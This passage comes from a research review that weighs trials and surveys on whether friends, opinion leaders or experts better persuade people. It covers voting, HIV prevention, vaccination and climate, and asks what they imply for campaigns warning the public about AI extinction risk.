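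The trial also lost much of the benefit of random assignment. Of the 26 teachers assigned, 15 stayed for both years, and several of the others left after a hurricane disrupted lessons. Only 42.9% of eligible households responded. In the second year the comparison teachers taught the course too, so only the first year allowed a randomized comparison. Some parents also received their questionnaire from the child who had just taken the course, and may have given the answers they thought the child wanted.

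Even if the trial had been flawless, it would not settle the question about AI, because no parents heard the same material from a teacher, a scientist or a television programme. The children had also studied the subject for part of a school year, so they probably knew more about it than many of their parents, and what they had learned had the backing of a school. Most friends who bring up AI risk will have neither advantage. Coastal families can also see flooding and erosion for themselves, but nobody can check the danger from AI that way.

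### Friends compared with experts

None of these trials compared how friends and experts affect belief. A few studies on other subjects come closer, but each lacks the crucial measurement.

*The Effectiveness of Interventions for Increasing COVID-19 Vaccine Uptake*, a systematic review, describes an online experiment in which participants chose between hypothetical text reminders about vaccination. They preferred a text from Britain's National Health Service or their own doctor to one from their best friend. This agrees with the polls in which researchers ranked first for guidance on AI safety. But the experiment measured only which sender participants preferred, not whether a doctor's text would have persuaded more of them.

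Hoeken and Strick cite a 2013 survey by Hannah Brenkert-Smith and colleagues on how people judge the wildfire danger to their area. Talking with neighbours was as strongly linked as expert information to how likely people thought a fire was. Of the two, only talking with neighbours was linked to how bad they thought a fire would be. However, the survey didn't assign conversations at random, and neighbours may judge the danger similarly because they see the same dry forest.

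Friends may also help people remember what an expert told them. *Countering the Forgetting of Novel Health Information with 'Social Boosting'* (2025) reports on a trial in which researchers randomly chose which of 176 villages would receive lessons on maternal and child health. In the final survey, the lessons had improved knowledge of how to treat diarrhoea in young children by about 8% among people with two friends or fewer, and by about 18% among people with three or more. The researchers did not randomise how many friends people had, so differences in education or interest in health may explain some of this gap.

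If friends did cause the difference, they did so alongside the experts. A campaign could copy this by having a researcher explain AI risk to several members of the same circle, who might then remind each other of it. Hovland and Weiss found that the advantage of a trusted source faded within four weeks, so later conversations could matter more than who spoke first. However, the village trial measured knowledge of a treatment that doctors agree on. Friends who discuss a disputed danger may persuade each other not to worry about it.

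### Friends who talk people out of worrying

A trusted relative who thinks AI risk is nonsense is also a personal messenger. Campaigners choose what their volunteers say but can't control what relatives tell the listener afterwards. If the listener's husband works in software and laughs at the idea, one remark from him may undo the volunteer's work.

An Argentine election trial shows how much conversations with friends and relatives could matter. In *Political Information and Network Effects*, Egorov, Guriev and colleagues (2025) randomised the distribution of leaflets during the 2023 presidential campaign. The leaflets gave an expert assessment of the likely effects of some of Javier Milei's proposals. Argentina reports results for groups of voters within each precinct, so the researchers could separate the votes of those who got leaflets from those of their neighbours who didn't.

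The leaflets reduced support for Milei among the people who received them, as the campaign intended, but raised it among their neighbours who received none by enough to help him overall. A second trial, with its analysis fixed in advance, found the same opposite effects. Egorov and colleagues used a survey experiment to trace the rise among neighbours to the minority of readers who disbelieved the leaflet. These readers were keener than others to discuss it, and they won people over to Milei.

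A small group could do the same to a warning about AI. In a made-up example, 1,000 people read a leaflet by AI researchers, and 20 of them become more worried. Another 100 find it ridiculous, and each tells three friends so. If one in ten of those 300 friends becomes less worried, the leaflet has raised concern in 20 people and lowered it in 30. A trial that surveyed only the readers would miss those 30 friends, so the leaflet would appear to have raised concern overall.

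The same could happen when the first messenger is a friend, since the listener may repeat the conversation as a joke. Researchers could detect this with the method Bond and colleagues used to look for extra votes among users' close friends. They would randomly choose who hears the warning, then survey both the listeners and the people close to them.

Friends can also lower concern unintentionally by leaving out the risks. In a second version of their food-preservation experiment, Hoeken and Strick gave 210 adults a text that listed three benefits and three risks, then had them write what they would tell a friend who asked about the method. Of those who understood the task, 58% mentioned at least one benefit, but only 21% mentioned any risk. The text listed the benefits first, and one benefit nearly restated the technology's purpose, which explains part of the gap.

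That result conflicts with the chains of retelling described earlier, in which the share of negative statements grew. One of those experiments may help explain the difference. People who thought the product was risky tended to drop its benefits and stress its harms, while people who saw little risk did the reverse. If the same holds for AI, a worried friend would make a warning more frightening, while a friend who enjoys using a chatbot might pass on news about it and forget the warning.

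Expert warnings about AI could backfire as the Argentine leaflets did, depending partly on whom people see as the establishment. Egorov and colleagues think backfiring is especially likely when a campaign criticises an outsider. AI companies are rich and widely distrusted, so they are unlikely to attract the sympathy an outsider might. But a listener who resents being lectured by scientists could see the researchers as the elite and believe the brother-in-law who mocks them.

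## Trials with recruited opinion leaders and local figures

Volunteers in the election trials mostly contacted people they already knew. A campaign can also find the people a community listens to, train them, and ask them to spread its message. Researchers have tested this for decades, mainly in health, with mixed results.

### How to find an opinion leader

The most thorough way to identify opinion leaders, called the sociometric method, is to ask everyone in a group whom they go to for advice and pick the people named most often. Asking a few well-placed informants, such as bartenders or senior nurses, takes fewer resources. Researchers can also ask people to rate their own influence, recruit by formal position, or accept whoever volunteers. *Gathering opinion leader data for a tailored implementation intervention in secondary healthcare* warns that people who nominate themselves may have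 little credibility with others.

Kunz-Lomelin, Mauldin and Valente (2025), in *Increasing Equity Through Technology*, compared ways of identifying opinion leaders at seven Texas clinics, where 93 of the 121 employees took part. They counted 16 people as opinion leaders because at least 17 colleagues went to each for advice. Three simpler methods tended to identify the same people: self-rated influence, formal position, and colleagues' nominations of leaders on new technology. Willingness to volunteer as a leader did not, though with so few leaders the study could have missed a modest overlap.

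Most campaigns start with volunteers, but the people keenest to talk about AI may not be the ones their neighbours consult. Kunz-Lomelin and colleagues also note that early adopters of a new idea often have few ties to the rest of their network. This may be true of people who worried about AI years before their neighbours did.

It is less clear that better selection methods produce better results. *Local opinion leaders* (Flodgren, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 24 randomised trials in health care. The median improvement was 10 percentage points in trials that used the sociometric method and 11 in trials that asked informants. But the two groups of trials tested different treatments, and only 30% to 67% of the people surveyed in the sociometric trials replied.

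### Gossips, elders and trusted villagers

In two trials in rural India, Banerjee, Chandrasekhar and colleagues (2019, *Using Gossips to Spread Information*) randomly assigned the method for choosing people to spread information. In the first, they told three or five households in each of 213 Karnataka villages about a promotion in which anyone who rang a certain number would win cash or a mobile phone. They chose the households at random in a third of the villages and chose respected elders in another third. In the rest, they chose what the paper calls gossips, people whom other villagers had named as good at spreading news.

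Villages where gossips received the news averaged 11.7 calls, compared with 8.1 where randomly chosen households received it and 6.9 where elders did. Chance could explain the gap between gossips and random households, partly because some of the random households included gossips. In a more precise comparison, villages where at least one gossip received the news produced about 3.8 more calls than villages where none did.

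The researchers left one village out of the main analysis because it produced 106 calls. Someone there had put up posters, so the calls are not evidence about word of mouth. But a campaign might learn from the village that a good local messenger can also reach many people at once, with something like a poster.

The second trial concerned childhood vaccination, because elders may have considered a raffle too trivial for them. In 521 villages in Haryana, the researchers asked six people per village to spread word of monthly vaccination camps, and reminded them by text and telephone for a year. This time they also tested trust directly, by asking residents of some villages to name people whose advice many villagers believed and followed.

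| How researchers chose the six messengers | Children vaccinated at an average monthly camp |
|---|---|
| At random | 18.1 |
| Good at spreading news | 4.9 more |
| Trusted | 1.8 more |
| Both trusted and good at spreading news | 2.4 more |

Only the gossips did detectably better than random villagers, and that result was borderline (p = 0.05). The estimates for trusted people were too imprecise to rule out either no benefit or a benefit as large as the gossips'. The trial does not support choosing messengers by trust alone, even for a decision about a child's health. But the messengers mostly passed on practical information about camps and vaccines, and trust may matter more for messages that are hard to believe, such as warnings of human extinction.

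Villagers could name good messengers despite knowing little about the network around them. In the Karnataka villages, 47% of people could not even guess whether two given residents had a tie. Banerjee and colleagues showed mathematically that people don't need this knowledge. Someone who keeps a rough count of whose news reaches them can gradually learn whose news travels furthest. The paper measures this reach by diffusion centrality:

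DC = (w + w² + … + wᵀ) · **1**

Here w is a table of the probability that each person passes news to each of the others, and T is the number of rounds before people lose interest. Multiplying by **1**, a column of ones, adds up the expected number of times each person hears the news.

Suppose each person passes news to each contact with a probability of 0.5, and the news spreads for two rounds. Anna has four contacts, each of whom has three contacts, counting Anna. On average, her news is heard 2 times in the first round (4 × 0.5) and 3 times in the second (2 × 3 × 0.5), for a total of 5. Ben has only three contacts, but each of them has seven, so his news is heard 1.5 + 5.25 = 6.75 times on average. A campaign that chose the person with the most contacts would recruit Anna, though their neighbours might correctly name Ben as the better spreader of news.

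### Popular men in gay bars

The best-known attempt to change behaviour through opinion leaders began during the AIDS epidemic. In *HIV risk behavior reduction following intervention with key opinion leaders of population*, Kelly, St. Lawrence and colleagues (1991) tested this approach in gay bars in small southern American cities. Bartenders named popular customers, whom the researchers trained to recommend safer sex to friends and acquaintances.

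CDC's *Popular Opinion Leader (POL)* (2022), a review by the US public health agency, describes the method. In four weekly 90-minute sessions, the men rehearsed conversations in which they corrected misconceptions, explained how they reduced their own risk, and recommended that the listener do the same. Each agreed to have at least 14 such conversations. To prompt questions, they wore buttons with the project's logo, which also appeared on posters in the bars. Later guidance, summarised in *Using opinion leaders to address intervention gaps in concussion prevention*, calls for training 15% of the target population, far more people than a campaign might expect to need.

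The researchers randomly chose one of three cities, Biloxi in Mississippi, to receive the programme first. Three to six months after it ended, condom use during anal intercourse had risen by 16% there, and the proportion of men with more than one partner had fallen by 18%. Little changed in the other two cities, where the bars had only brochures and posters.

Because the programme first ran in only one city, a local event could have produced the same result. The researchers later ran it in the other two cities and found the same pattern, which makes that explanation less likely. But they relied on men's reports of their own sex lives, and those who had seen the posters knew which answers the researchers hoped for. They also surveyed a new sample of customers each time, so a change in the mix of men in the bars could have affected the results.

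A larger trial, published in 1997 and meant to settle the matter, found a 37% fall in unprotected anal intercourse, according to another CDC document. But its analysis left out 8 of the 16 intended cities. In the other 8, it left out men who were transient or had an exclusive partner, about a third of those surveyed. These exclusions make the result weaker evidence than its size suggests.

### Why the international trial found no advantage

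The US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH) then funded a much larger test, reported in *Results of the NIMH Collaborative HIV/Sexually Transmitted Disease Prevention Trial* (2010). Between 2002 and 2007, researchers matched venues in pairs and randomly chose one of each pair for the opinion leader programme. According to aidsmap's *Popular opinion leaders add no benefit to intensive HIV prevention*, 18,147 people took part. The venues were markets in China, wine shops in India, neighbourhoods in Peru, trade school dormitories in Russia and villages in Zimbabwe.

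After two years, the share of people reporting unprotected sex had fallen by about a third in both groups. New sexually transmitted infections, which were detected by laboratory tests rather than self-reports, fell by about a fifth in both. Genital herpes was less common in the opinion leader groups in China and Russia, but a couple of such differences could arise by chance when several infections are tested in five countries.

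The researchers blamed the comparison group's unusually good care. Everyone in the trial had three 45-minute interviews about their sexual behaviour, received testing, counselling and treatment, and could get free or cheap condoms. If this persuaded most of the people who could be persuaded, opinion leaders could add little. The explanation is plausible, but the trial could not test it, because no group had opinion leaders without the other services. There was also no group without either, so the trial can't show how much of the decline would have happened anyway.

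Another explanation is that the method depends on the community. Kalichman (2010), in *Social and Structural HIV Prevention in Alcohol-Serving Establishments*, concluded that programmes of this kind had reduced risk in American gay bars but not in gay bars elsewhere or in other populations. Customers of a small-city gay bar around 1990 shared an identity and faced the same danger, and many knew each other, whereas shoppers at a market may have much less in common. The early American results may also have been too favourable, given their reliance on self-reports and the missing cities.

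These explanations have different implications for AI risk. If good services left no room for improvement, opinion leaders might do well where people have heard little about AI risk from other sources. Heavy news coverage of AI would then make opinion leaders less useful, as it might friends' reminders. If the method needs a close community with a shared danger, a campaign would do better among illustrators or truck drivers worried about their jobs than among the general public worried about extinction.

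Getting people to talk is also easier than getting them to change. In *The women's health project*, a dissertation that adapted the method for women, trained leaders knew more about HIV and became better at discussing it, but their own intentions and risky behaviour did not change. A campaign that counts conversations about AI could likewise report success before it has changed what anyone does.

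### Respected colleagues in health care

Health researchers have also tested whether respected colleagues can persuade doctors and nurses to follow the best evidence. Because these trials randomly assign opinion leaders to hospitals, they address whether the leaders cause a change in practice, which the tetracycline study in *Medical Innovation* could not settle. Flodgren and colleagues found a median improvement of 10.8 percentage points. If half of patients would otherwise have received the recommended treatment, about 61% would receive it with an opinion leader's help.

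| What the trials compared | Trials | Median improvement in percentage points | Middle half of results |
|---|---|---|---|
| All comparisons together | 18 | 10.8 | 3.5 to 14.6 |
| Opinion leaders or nothing | 5 | 9.2 | −0.3 to 15 |
| Opinion leaders or one other method | 2 | 13.8 | 12 to 15.5 (full range) |
| Other methods with or without opinion leaders | 5 | 7.1 | −1.4 to 19 |
| Opinion leaders plus other methods, or nothing | 10 | 10.3 | 0.6 to 15.8 |

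The reviewers thought 7.1 points might be the best estimate of what opinion leaders contribute, since both groups in those trials received the same lectures, feedback or other help. They rated the evidence on professionals' behaviour as moderately certain, but could not tell whether patients' health improved. None of the trials reported costs.

Two trials compared opinion leaders with another way of delivering advice. In Hong Kong, nurses who learned about urinary catheters from opinion leaders followed good practice 12 points more often than nurses who attended a standard lecture. In Canada, opinion leaders did about 15 points better than a programme that gave doctors feedback on their own records. These are among the few results that favour a local messenger over a more impersonal one. But both trials randomised groups and analysed the data as if they had randomised individuals, which makes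 the results look more certain than they are. The teaching methods also differed, not only the teachers.

In a trial on colon cancer, an outside expert lectured doctors in both groups shortly before local opinion leaders began work in one of them. Practice improved greatly in both groups, and the opinion leaders added little. As in the NIMH trial, there may have been no room left for them to improve practice further. Similarly, if a good lecture by an AI researcher convinces a congregation, the pastor's endorsement may change few more minds.

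A respected name by itself also had little effect. In three trials, opinion leaders only signed summaries of evidence that the researchers faxed to patients' doctors. Two found no effect. The third found one, but it also gave patients information and reminders, which may explain its success. At Yale, by contrast, the name on an article changed students' opinions within minutes. Changing how a doctor prescribes is harder, and may take a conversation in which the doctor can raise objections.

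The trials reveal little about what makes an opinion leader effective. For this reason, *'It depends'*, a review of 86 systematic reviews, questions how useful Flodgren and colleagues' findings are. *Changing hearts and minds* points out that researchers define opinion leaders by their informal influence, but often have them give tutorials or run meetings. Some of the measured effect may therefore come from good teaching.

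### Pupils and the norms of a school

Opinion leaders can also influence people by showing what their group approves of. In *Changing climates of conflict* (2016), Elizabeth Levy Paluck, Hana Shepherd and Peter Aronow tested this in 56 American middle schools with 24,191 pupils. They mapped friendships by asking pupils whom they spent time with. They then invited randomly chosen pupils in randomly chosen schools to campaign against bullying and other conflict.

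The pupils decided which problems to tackle and how. "We wanted the message to come from the students themselves," Paluck told CNN (2016). The pupils made up slogans and put them on posters and online beside their own photographs. Because the members of each group were chosen at random, some groups included more of the pupils who attracted the most attention from others.

News reports said that the programme cut reports of conflict by 30%. Paluck, Shepherd and Aronow (2018), in *Correction*, lowered this to 25% and noted that the overall effect was not statistically significant, so it could be due to chance. The study also found that the programme worked better in schools whose groups had more well-connected pupils. This supports the idea that some people have unusual influence, which cascade models had called into question for large populations. But in a school, nearly everyone can see what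 a popular pupil does, and influence does not have to spread through a long chain.

Pupils could join in by behaving differently, without accepting any new fact. Similarly, a well-liked colleague who openly worries about AI might make the worry seem respectable, which could lead people who already share it to say so without convincing anyone who doesn't.

### Doctors, pastors and shared identity

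Doctors and pastors have standing because of their role, and they may also share the listener's background or know the listener personally. Trials rarely separate the effects of these advantages.

Alsan, Garrick and Graziani (2019), in *Does Diversity Matter for Health?*, came close to isolating the effect of shared identity. They invited Black men in Oakland, California, to a clinic for free preventive care and randomly assigned each to a Black or a non-Black male doctor. All the doctors had medical training and none was the patient's usual doctor, so expertise and familiarity were roughly equal. The men chose services after seeing a photograph of their doctor and could change their choices after meeting him.

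Before meeting their doctors, men in both groups chose similar numbers of services. Afterwards, those with Black doctors chose every service more often, especially the invasive ones. The Journal of Blacks in Higher Education's *How Greater Diversity in the Physician Workforce Would Reduce Racial Health Disparities* (2018) gives figures from an early version of the study. Black doctors increased uptake of diabetes screening by 47% and cholesterol screening by 72%, and their patients were 29% more likely to raise other health problems.

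The photograph had no clear effect, so the doctor's race was not enough by itself to earn the men's trust. It seems to have mattered once they talked, perhaps because the men spoke more openly or the doctors explained things better. Few doctors took part, so some of the difference may come from their individual manner. For AI risk, the result suggests that a campaign aimed at truck drivers would gain little from putting a truck driver's face on an advertisement, and more from having one talk to them.

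Experts who are strangers to their audience can still have an effect when they reach enough people. Before Thanksgiving and Christmas in 2020, doctors and nurses recorded short videos asking Americans not to travel because of COVID-19. Emily Breza and colleagues (2021) showed the videos as Facebook advertisements to millions of people in randomly chosen areas of 13 states. In the three days before each holiday, distance travelled fell by about one percentage point more in counties with heavy advertising than in counties with little. Recorded infections after the holidays were about 3.5% lower in the areas that received the videos.

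The effect on travel was small, but the advertisements needed no volunteers and reached more people than any network of trained neighbours could. The trial had no version with actors, officials or patients, so it can't show how much the standing of the doctors and nurses contributed. They were also speaking about their own field, unlike a family doctor who warns about AI.

Church leaders in Tanzania persuaded more men to be circumcised, in a trial that Jennifer Downs and colleagues published in 2017. Health teams offered circumcision, which reduces men's risk of catching HIV, in 16 villages. In half of them, church leaders first attended a seminar taught by a pastor and a clinician. About 53% of men in those villages were circumcised during the campaign, compared with about 30% in the others.

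Many villagers' doubts were religious, and the church leaders had authority on those even though they weren't medical experts. A pastor in the United States may be in a similar position on AI. Her congregation may want her view on whether anyone has the right to risk building a system that escapes its makers' control, even if she has no special knowledge of whether that could happen. Familiarity probably also helped in Tanzania, since the leaders lived among their listeners, but the trial didn't test this by having visiting pastors deliver the same message in another group of villages.

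Leaders may also need support from other activities. *Project ACCLAIM*, a study of maternal health and HIV in Eswatini, Uganda and Zimbabwe, compared programs that used community leaders alone, leaders and community events, or leaders, events and peer groups. The programs with more components changed beliefs and attitudes more, but they also involved more contact, so the study can't show that peers were better messengers than leaders.

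### From health behaviour to a distant danger

Most of these trials measured actions such as getting a vaccination, having a blood test or making a school calmer. People could see the benefit or expect it fairly soon, and many listeners already wanted it. A warning about AI catastrophe offers no similar benefit. These trials, like the election trials, are therefore better evidence that a messenger can get worried people to act than that a messenger can make sceptics worry.

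Some evidence suggests that opinion leaders can produce lasting changes in attitudes. *Reducing HIV-related stigma and discrimination in healthcare settings*, a systematic review, describes a trial by Li and colleagues in 40 hospitals, half of which trained popular staff as opinion leaders. A year later, staff in those hospitals were less prejudiced against patients with HIV and less inclined to avoid treating them. However, the trial measured attitudes toward patients whom staff met at work rather than concern about a distant danger.

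Climate change is a closer parallel. In *A Two-Step Flow of Influence?*, Matthew Nisbet and John Kotcher (2009) proposed recruiting opinion leaders to engage the public with it. They discussed how to find and train such people, using Al Gore's training of volunteer speakers as an example. They expected online campaigns to involve trade-offs compared with face-to-face ones. The article drew on earlier research and did not test whether recruited leaders changed anyone's mind.

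Surveys offer some guidance on whom to recruit. ecoAmerica's *On Climate Change, It's a Matter of Trust* describes a survey of 1,737 Americans about whom they would trust for guidance on solutions to climate change. More religious and more conservative people placed more trust in religious leaders. Trust in health professionals was unrelated to party, which would make doctors useful on a subject that divides voters. Christians tended not to trust their fellow congregants, however, so trust in a pastor may not extend to volunteers from the congregation. Like other trust ratings, these results don't show who would persuade people.

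In the clearest trial of a local figure's effect on climate belief, Irina Feygina and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned local news viewers in Chicago and Miami to watch three short videos by a well-known TV weather presenter from their own city. One group saw reports on how climate change was affecting the area, and the other saw ordinary weather reports. Those who saw the climate reports were more concerned about climate change and more likely to accept that it was happening, that humans were causing it and that it was harming their community.

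A familiar local figure can therefore raise concern about a long-term danger, at least immediately after the message. But the same presenter appeared in both sets of videos, so the trial tested the effect of the message and couldn't show whether the choice of presenter mattered. A climate scientist reading the same script might have done as well. Viewers also already rely on these presenters for weather forecasts, and few local figures would have a similar advantage when talking about AI.

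Nisbet and Kotcher also warned that recruiting opinion leaders can undermine the trust that made them worth recruiting. If a neighbour starts repeating a campaign's talking points, people may begin to see her as its representative. There is little evidence on this. The men in Biloxi wore the project's logo and still seemed to influence their friends, which suggests that a visible link to a campaign doesn't always end a person's influence. Flodgren and colleagues could not determine whether giving opinion leaders a formal role weakens their influence, because most trials described what the leaders did too vaguely.

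The danger may be greater with AI than with HIV, because AI companies and their critics both spend money to influence the public, whereas nobody in the bars stood to gain from the disease. A pastor who receives a grant to preach about AI risk could look as compromised to her congregation as a company spokesman, particularly if they learn about the grant from someone else. The pupils in Paluck's trial avoided part of this problem by choosing their own issues and words. A campaign on AI could give its messengers the same freedom, but some would then talk about jobs or children's screen time instead of extinction.

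## Tests of AI risk messages and of who delivers them

The trials on voting, health and climate are only indirect evidence of how people would respond to a warning about AI. No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned people to hear about AI catastrophe from a friend, an expert, a journalist or a company leader. Two experiments varied who delivered a message about AI, but on subjects far from catastrophe. Studies of warnings about catastrophe either kept the messenger the same or changed the words along with the messenger.

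### Scientists and journalists on AI's electricity use

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, came closest to changing only the messenger. They randomly divided 2,142 American adults into five groups. Four groups read a short text about AI and the environment, and the control group read nothing. The favourable text said that AI could cut energy use in American buildings by about 8% by 2050. The unfavourable one said that putting AI into every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland. Each text had two almost identically worded versions, one crediting scientists and the other crediting the news.

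Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to +100. The table gives the change compared with the control group.

| Text | Credited to scientists | Credited to the news |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| Unfavourable | −28.4 | −30.4 |

The content of the message moved opinions by 20 to 30 points, while changing the messenger made a difference of about two points at most. The messenger detectably affected only one of the study's outcomes, the appeal of an AI-enabled fridge, which rose more when the good news came from scientists. The study measured so many outcomes that this result could easily be chance. Brodeur and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment on home heating in which four kinds of messenger did equally well despite differing in knowledge and trustworthiness.

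This was a weak test of messengers, however. Some readers saw "a recent news article" in place of "a recent scientific study", and neither source had a name, face or voice. The journalists were also reporting scientists' findings, so both groups may have credited the numbers to scientists. If so, the result is mildly encouraging for non-experts, because the message worked almost as well second-hand. A friend who passes on a researcher's warning might do as well, though people accept electricity figures on someone else's word much more easily than a forecast of human extinction.

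The study could also have missed a modest effect. The researchers planned for at least 394 people per group, enough to detect a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation, or about ten percentage points on a yes-or-no question that splits people evenly. They would probably not have detected a gap of three or four points between two messengers.

The unfavourable text was only about electricity, but it also lowered ratings of AI's effect on humanity in general by 10.5 points. The favourable text did not reliably raise those ratings. A neighbour who complains about a data centre may therefore make people more uneasy about AI as a whole, even without mentioning catastrophe.

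### Expert critics on Chinese social media

In *Expertise and emotion*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) made the difference in expertise more obvious. They showed 102 students in China 24 invented posts critical of AI, in the style of the social media site Weibo. Half appeared under profiles that raters had judged expert, modelled on scientists, AI company executives and professionals who recommend AI tools. The rest appeared under profiles with little apparent expertise. In each set, half the posts were emotional and half were calmer.

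The students rated AI as slightly more useful after reading criticism from experts than after reading criticism from non-experts (4.77 versus 4.58 on a seven-point scale). Liu and colleagues suggest that students distrusted the experts and moved toward the opposite view. But the study had no group that read praise and no group that read nothing, so all the posts may have lowered opinions of AI, with the experts' posts lowering them less. Criticism from someone who works with AI might also have reminded the students what it can do.

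Usefulness is a poor measure of concern, since someone can think AI is both very useful and very dangerous. The researchers' anxiety questions come closer to measuring concern, because they covered whether AI might harm humans in pursuit of a goal and whether it posed substantial risks to society. Emotional posts made students more anxious than calm posts did, by 1.05 points when the writer was an expert and 0.71 points when the writer was not. Calm criticism from experts produced the least anxiety, while emotional posts produced about the same anxiety whoever wrote them.

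An expert's calm may itself reassure people. If so, a professor who calmly explains how AI could kill everyone might worry an audience less than a visibly frightened friend would. The experiment is weak evidence for this, because each invented profile had its own pair of posts. The experts and non-experts therefore also wrote different things, and a few unusually worrying posts could have produced the pattern.

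### Warnings from famous people

The same problem is worse in studies that used real speakers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) randomly assigned AI experts to read one of four passages. One was by Stuart Russell, who wrote a leading AI textbook. The others were an older warning about technology by Bill Joy, a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, and a *WIRED* article that left out catastrophe. This design can compare the passages, but if Russell's did best, the result wouldn't show whether his standing or his argument was responsible.

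A study of the American and Dutch public, described in *Paper Summary*, used videos of warnings by Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking and articles from Salon and Vox. These items differed in speaker, argument and medium all at once. The study also had no control group. According to *Paper Summary*, all participants in a survey received the same item and answered questions before and after it.

A follow-up, *AI X-risk in the News*, had 350 participants, with 50 in each survey. At that size, a result near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points either way. Only very large differences between news items would stand out, so studies this small can't rank messengers even roughly.

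### What headlines about extinction do

A messenger can only strengthen or weaken a message's effect, so it helps to know how large that effect is. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) measured it in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the style was the same across topics.

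The headlines about catastrophe strengthened people's belief that AI could cause one, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. A rise of 0.31 points on a ten-point scale was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign that the headlines drew attention away from present harms such as bias and misinformation, which is a common criticism of extinction warnings. Participants still thought present harms more likely than a catastrophe.

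A quarter of a point is a reasonable effect for a minute of reading. But if hearing the same warning from a friend made it 50% more effective, the friend's advantage over the headlines would be only about an eighth of a point, which would take a large experiment to detect. The researchers measured beliefs immediately after the reading, so these results don't show how much of the effect remained a week later.

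### An evening at Harvard

A longer message from a live speaker appears to have a larger effect, though the evidence is weaker. On 11 March 2026, about 180 people came to Harvard to hear Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, discuss his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for 13 minutes, talked for 35 with Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department, who raised objections, and then took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports what the audience thought at both points.

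The 89 people who answered both times were asked to assume that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and the rest didn't change them, with the largest changes among those who knew least.

| Familiarity with the arguments before the talk | People | Share who raised their estimate | Average change in percentage points |
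|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | −4 |

There was no control group, so the rise could have other causes. People who have just spent an hour with an author may give the answer he hopes for, even anonymously, and newcomers may be the most likely to do this. Forty people took the first survey but not the second, and they may have been less impressed. Soares was also assessing his own talk, although the paper acknowledges that its sample was small and self-selected.

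Before the talk, 93% of the audience already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll. An expert stranger can apparently influence people who chose to spend an evening listening to him, but most people would never come. Friends could help by persuading reluctant people to attend, which this study did not examine. Researchers could test this by giving randomly chosen ticket holders a second ticket for a friend who would not otherwise have attended.

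### Extinction compared with jobs, children and the environment

Campaigners often want people to act as well as worry, and warnings of extinction have done badly at prompting action. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) asked 1,063 Americans which of 18 messages, three on each of six themes, would make them most likely to do something, such as sign a petition or contact a representative. Messages about jobs came first, those about children also scored well, and those about extinction came last. The lead researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to engage the public with AI.

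In this method, called maximum difference scaling, each respondent saw four of the 18 messages at a time and picked the most and least compelling, 15 times over. This prevents people from rating everything highly, but it measures only relative preference. Someone who would sign a petition after reading any of the messages could rank jobs first and extinction last, and so could someone whom none of them would persuade to sign. The result therefore doesn't show whether the messages about jobs or extinction had any effect.

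Each theme had only three messages, so its score also depends a good deal on wording. One unpopular message about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health, which would otherwise have been about zero. Poor wording is a less convincing explanation for the low score of the extinction theme, which was worst or second-worst in most groups, though it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

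A British trial had a similar result for extinction. In March 2026, the Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different harms from AI. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. These scores come from *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a forum post by a technology entrepreneur, not from the Lab itself.

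The top score is exactly 100, which suggests that the index measures each harm relative to the most successful one. If so, a score of 14 does not mean that 14% of readers were willing to act. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, but the post doesn't give signing rates for each harm, so it is unclear whether people who read about extinction signed less often. In its funding request, Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, the Lab planned eight groups in each country. If it kept to that number, each group had about 430 people, enough to distinguish the highest-scoring harms from the lowest but perhaps not harms ranked next to each other.

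Jobs ranked first in the American test but well below the environment in the British one. The American test had no environmental theme, so the environment might have ranked first there too. A campaign can be fairly confident that extinction is a poor opening subject for most people, but much less confident about which subject to open with instead.

Trippenbach and colleagues explain the failure psychologically. They say people push away reminders of death, underestimate how fast things can grow, and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. The ranking did not test these explanations, and some evidence counts against the last one. King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026) describes an experiment by Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv in which more than 1,500 workers took tasks from either a human manager or an algorithm.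 Working under an algorithm had little effect on their views about AI in government decisions, while factual information changed those views significantly. The experiment did not cover extinction, which is a more frightening subject, but it suggests that people can change their minds about something they haven't experienced.

Trippenbach and colleagues cite the Erie County and Decatur studies as evidence that people take their views from those around them, but all 18 of their messages appeared on a screen with no named messenger. A friend might help most with extinction, the subject that came last, because people may find a warning about it somewhat less outlandish from someone they trust than from a stranger. Alternatively, friends might find it easier to talk about jobs. An experiment that varied both the subject and the messenger could test these possibilities.

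### Telling people that scientists agree

Climate campaigners often quote the share of scientists who accept that humans are causing climate change. The theory behind this, the gateway belief model, holds that people who learn that scientists agree will revise their own beliefs and then support action. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two experiments that applied the model to AI used for social good. Messages about consensus had only an indirect effect. They made people think that scientists agreed, which made them more hopeful and favourable towards AI, and this in turn increased their support for AI research and willingness to raise awareness.

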